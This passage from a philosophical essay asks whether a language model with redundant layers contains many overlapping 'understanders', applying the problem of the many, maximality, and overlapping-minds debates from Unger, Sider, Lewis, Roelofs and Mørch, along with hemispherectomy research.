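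The number grows quickly if several layers are dispensable, as pruning experiments suggest. Suppose that ten of the 32 are redundant, so that the model still understands after losing any four or fewer of them. There is one way to remove none of the ten, and there are 10 ways to remove one, 45 to remove two, 120 to remove three and 210 to remove four:

$$1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210 = 386$$

Each of these 386 networks, including the full one, would understand if it ran alone, and all of them are inside the same model.

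The total may be unclear as well as large, though most people would expect it to be one. There are 252 ways to remove five of the ten layers, and if it is unclear which of the resulting networks understand, the total could be anything from 386 to 638. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (2025) defends a similar conclusion about counting conscious beings on many naturalistic views of consciousness.

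### Clouds and brains

Philosophers call this the problem of the many, and the usual example is a cloud. A cloud's droplets thin out gradually, even though its edge looks sharp from the ground. Two candidates for being the cloud might differ only in one droplet, with one including a droplet at the far left and the other including a droplet at the far right instead. They can have the same number of droplets, the same mass and the same volume, so neither is a better candidate. There are a great many such pairs, which makes millions of equally good candidates, and if any of them is a cloud, all of them seem to be.

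Unger, in *The Mental Problems of the Many* (2004), applies this to people. A brain also overlaps with many near-duplicates that differ from it by a few particles, so one skull seems to contain billions of brains. Unger doesn't mind having billions of digestive systems, which seems little more than an odd way of talking, but he finds it incredible that billions of experiencers are all tasting his piece of chocolate.

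He insists that this isn't a sorites argument. In a sorites series each case is slightly worse than the last, and the differences add up. The candidate clouds are all equally good, so they don't form such a series. Bynoe and Jones report in *Solitude without Souls* that he thinks vague boundaries only make the candidates easier to notice. Networks illustrate this well, because their parts have exact boundaries and an engineer could list all 386 candidates by layer number. Even if an epistemicist discovered that understanding ends exactly at the fifth deletion, there would still be 386 candidates.

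Unger takes the problem as a reason to consider dualism seriously, since all the overlapping brains could support a single non-physical mind. Bynoe and Jones reply that a materialist can offer a solution with the same structure, in which the overlapping bodies are all parts of one material thing and only that thing has experiences. To get the right count, both views need the further principle that bodies which almost coincide never have different subjects, but neither explains why this principle is true.

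### Why part of a house isn't a house

Theodore Sider's solution starts from the fact that the part of a house that includes everything but one window isn't a second house, although it would be a house if the window had never existed. Philosophers call a term like "house" maximal because it doesn't apply to large parts of the things it applies to. Sider thinks "conscious" is maximal too, so a conscious thing must have the right internal nature and must not be a large part of something else that has it.

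If "understands" works this way, only the full Llama understands. When the engineer deletes layer 20, the remaining 31 layers begin to understand because they are no longer part of a larger network that understands.

Trenton Merricks, whose argument Sider was answering, thinks that consciousness depends only on what a thing is like in itself, and he rejects overlapping persons. In *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, Mørch (2025) recounts Merricks's argument that if persons overlapped, every haircut would be murder, because it would destroy the persons who consist partly of that hair. By the same reasoning, deleting any one redundant layer from the network would destroy the 256 understanders, out of 386 candidates, that include it, although the model would go on answering questions much as before.

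Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, accepts maximality for tables and houses but calls it a "wretched subterfuge" for consciousness. If a large part of you is internally just like something in excruciating pain, refusing to call its state "pain" because it belongs to something larger doesn't make its condition any better. This is a good objection if understanding requires consciousness. If understanding is reliable performance, denying that the 31 layers understand ignores nothing comparable to pain, and we can apply maximality to "understands" as we do to "house".

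### Nearly identical things

David Lewis suggested in "Many, but Almost One" (1993) that we often count things as one when they overlap almost completely. A person who says there is one cat on the mat is right for ordinary purposes, even if the mat holds many cat-shaped collections of particles that differ only slightly.

This works well for Llama with and without layer 20, which share 31 layers. It works less well for two 28-layer networks that are missing entirely different sets of four layers, and so share only 24. We can turn one into the other in four steps, each of which restores one missing layer, removes another, and leaves 27 of the 28 layers in place. If sharing 27 layers is enough to count as one and sharing 24 isn't, then each network in the series counts as one with the next, but the first doesn't count as one with the last. This is the heap argument again, applied to how much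 overlap is enough.

Bynoe and Jones think such ways of counting make Unger's problem hard to state but don't solve it. They seem right about experience, because a convention for counting can't change how many beings are in pain.

### Two minds with one experience

Luke Roelofs accepts that minds can overlap. In *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, he says that he and his brain are both conscious but share one stream of experience, and that his brain's consciousness adds nothing to his own. The solar system also contains his brain but doesn't share his experiences, because his brain has almost no control over what the solar system does and is hardly sensitive to what happens in most of it. In his view, a whole shares a part's experience only to the extent that the part is suitably connected to the rest.

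On a similar view of networks, Llama might contain 386 understanders that share one understanding. When Llama completes "Paris is in the country of", all 386 would share a single grasp of the fact.

Mørch argues that conscious minds can't overlap in this way. She prefers the view that a subject is just a bundle of unified experiences, meaning experiences that occur together from one point of view. Suppose one subject has a taste, a sound and an itch, and a smaller subject inside it has only the taste and the sound. The taste and the sound must be unified with the itch for the larger subject to exist, but they must not be unified with it for the smaller one to be a subject in its own right, so the two subjects can't both exist.

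Roelofs can avoid the contradiction by dropping the requirement that a subject's experiences are unified with nothing else. Mørch admits that this is consistent, but replies that a bundle of experiences without this limit doesn't have to be a subject. She can easily conceive of her visual experiences without supposing that they form a viewer of their own. She also allows that subjects can overlap if they are separate from their experiences, though she thinks we have no good reason to believe in such subjects. Her argument therefore makes overlap look less plausible but doesn't show that every theory must reject it. The argument also doesn't apply to understanding without experience, because it depends on what is experienced together.

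### What would follow morally

Jonathan Simon argues in "The Hard Problem of the Many" that overlapping minds would give people with more neurons a higher moral status, which he considers absurd. Cutter imagines a choice between relieving a large person's pain and a small person's equally intense pain. If every suitable part of a person counts as a separate sufferer, we should help the large person, who contains vastly more sufferers.

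Redundant layers would have the same effect in a network that could suffer. If up to four of ten spare layers can be removed, there are 386 candidate sufferers. If the engineer adds ten more spare layers and up to four of the twenty can be removed, there are 6,196. Adding layers the network didn't need would have multiplied the number of sufferers by about 16.

Mørch cites Roelofs and Jeff Sebo's reply that perhaps we should count pains instead of the subjects who share them. The 386 candidates would then have one pain between them. Cutter finds this implausible, because it seems worse for two people to feel a single pain than for one person to feel it. That judgement is more convincing when we picture two separate people than when the second person is the first minus a neuron.

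The same issue has come up in debates about comparing human and animal welfare. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million. If every 220 million neurons formed a conscious subsystem, a human would contain about 390 of them. Even someone who gives this idea a 4% chance, and otherwise counts one subject per brain, should expect about 17 subjects in a human for each one in a chicken. But brains may not divide like this, and it isn't clear that a subsystem suffers whenever the whole person does.

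### What the missing layer was doing

Another reply applies specifically to networks. Leaving a droplet out of a candidate cloud doesn't change the other droplets, but deleting a layer changes what later layers receive. Without layer 5, for instance, layer 6 no longer receives the (0, 1, 0) that layer 5 added to the residual stream in the earlier example. The full model therefore doesn't run the pruned model's computation. Tests of the pruned model show that its 31 layers understand when they run that computation, but they run a different one inside the full model.

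This is a good reason not to infer a second understander from a pruning experiment alone. But the difference can be tiny. If layer 5 added only (0, 0.001, 0), it would be strange to say that this addition stopped the other 31 layers from understanding, and someone who believes that small changes never make the difference can't consistently say so.

The reply is weaker still if the engineer deletes the last layer. Given the same text, layers 0 to 30 do what they did in the full model, only now their result goes straight to the output table without the last layer's addition. She could also attach a second output table after layer 30 and get the pruned model's answer while the full model ran. Someone who equates understanding with performance can say that the 31 layers gave no answers until she attached it. But if understanding is the right internal organisation, it is harder to deny that the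 layers already understood, because that organisation was already operating.

Cutter discusses a way to remove the difference. He imagines a brain in a vat that lacks one neuron, while a computer compensates so that the rest stays as it would be in a normal brain. Similarly, the engineer could delete layer 5 and have another machine send its usual additions to layer 6. The other 31 layers would then be in exactly the same state as before. If they understand in this arrangement, and understanding depends only on what happens inside them, they also understood inside the full model. But we could instead say that the 31 layers and the machine understand together, in which case the experiment doesn't support the existence of a second understander.

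### People with one working hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one of the brain's hemispheres. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere of people after hemispherotomy* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 people with a disconnected hemisphere. The 22 with a recorded IQ scored between 47 and 102, with a median of 77. These scores show that one hemisphere can support a great deal of thought, though they don't measure the effect of surgery, since all the patients had serious brain damage or disease beforehand.

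Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, argues that the hemisphere left after a hemispherectomy must have been conscious before the operation. He reasons that patients can experience the loss of a hemisphere only if they have already experienced interacting with it, and he attributes that earlier experience to the part of the brain that survives. He concludes that an ordinary brain has at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole. By the same reasoning, there is another mind for the brain minus any single neuron.

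The weak step is assigning the earlier experience to the surviving hemisphere. A man who has lost a leg remembers running, but it doesn't follow that the rest of him used to run without it. Similarly, the whole person may have had the earlier experience and then lost part of his brain. Even if a thing's experiences depend only on its internal physical state, as Blackmon assumes, a hemisphere that exchanges signals with the other hemisphere is in a different state from one that works alone, just as layer 6 is in a different state when layer 5 is present.

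The surviving hemisphere may also change after surgery. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-functioning man six years after he had the surgery as an adult. His preserved hemisphere had more connectivity between networks than is found in healthy people. *Missing Brain Hemisphere Tied to Fortified Neural Networks* (Grens) reports similar findings in six adults who had surgery as children. These patients resemble a network after recovery training, so their current abilities are weak evidence of what the same hemisphere did before surgery.

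Blackmon has better evidence in the Wada test. Doctors put one hemisphere to sleep for a few minutes while the patient does language and memory tasks with the other, which leaves the brain little time to reorganise. But as he notes, the drug usually reaches only two of the three main arteries on that side, so part of the hemisphere may stay awake. The test also shows only what one hemisphere can do while the other is asleep.

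Organisation doesn't settle whether a hemisphere is conscious either. In eight patients whose disconnected hemisphere was intact enough to analyse, Bauer and colleagues found much of the usual activity in a network associated with introspection. They consider this activity necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Neuroscience News' *Can a Disconnected Brain Be Conscious?* reports that disconnected hemispheres also show slow waves like those of deep sleep, which suggests that awareness is reduced or absent.

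### "Would understand" and "understands"

If part of a network would understand on its own, it doesn't follow that the part understands now, while it belongs to the network. Similarly, a ship's first officer would be in command if the captain were ashore, but she isn't while the captain is aboard. The inference needs two further assumptions. One is that being part of something larger makes no difference to whether a thing understands. The other is that the part is already in the state it would be in alone, or in one similar enough.

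Sider rejects the assumption that being part of something larger makes no difference, at least for consciousness. Integrated information theory also conflicts with it, because it allows only one conscious system among any that overlap. Someone who equates understanding with performance can reject the assumption too, since the full model gives the answers and the embedded layers only help produce them.

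Blackmon accepts both assumptions for the brain and concludes that it contains many minds. Mørch points out that most neuroscientific theories of consciousness also imply overlapping minds unless their defenders add a rule against them. If a global workspace is enough for consciousness, for example, the same workspace minus one neuron should be conscious too. Someone who equates understanding with the right internal organisation may likewise have to accept many overlapping understanders in Llama, at least where removing some layers makes little difference to the rest. This is no more troubling than finding billions of overlapping digestive systems in one person, unless understanding involves experience.
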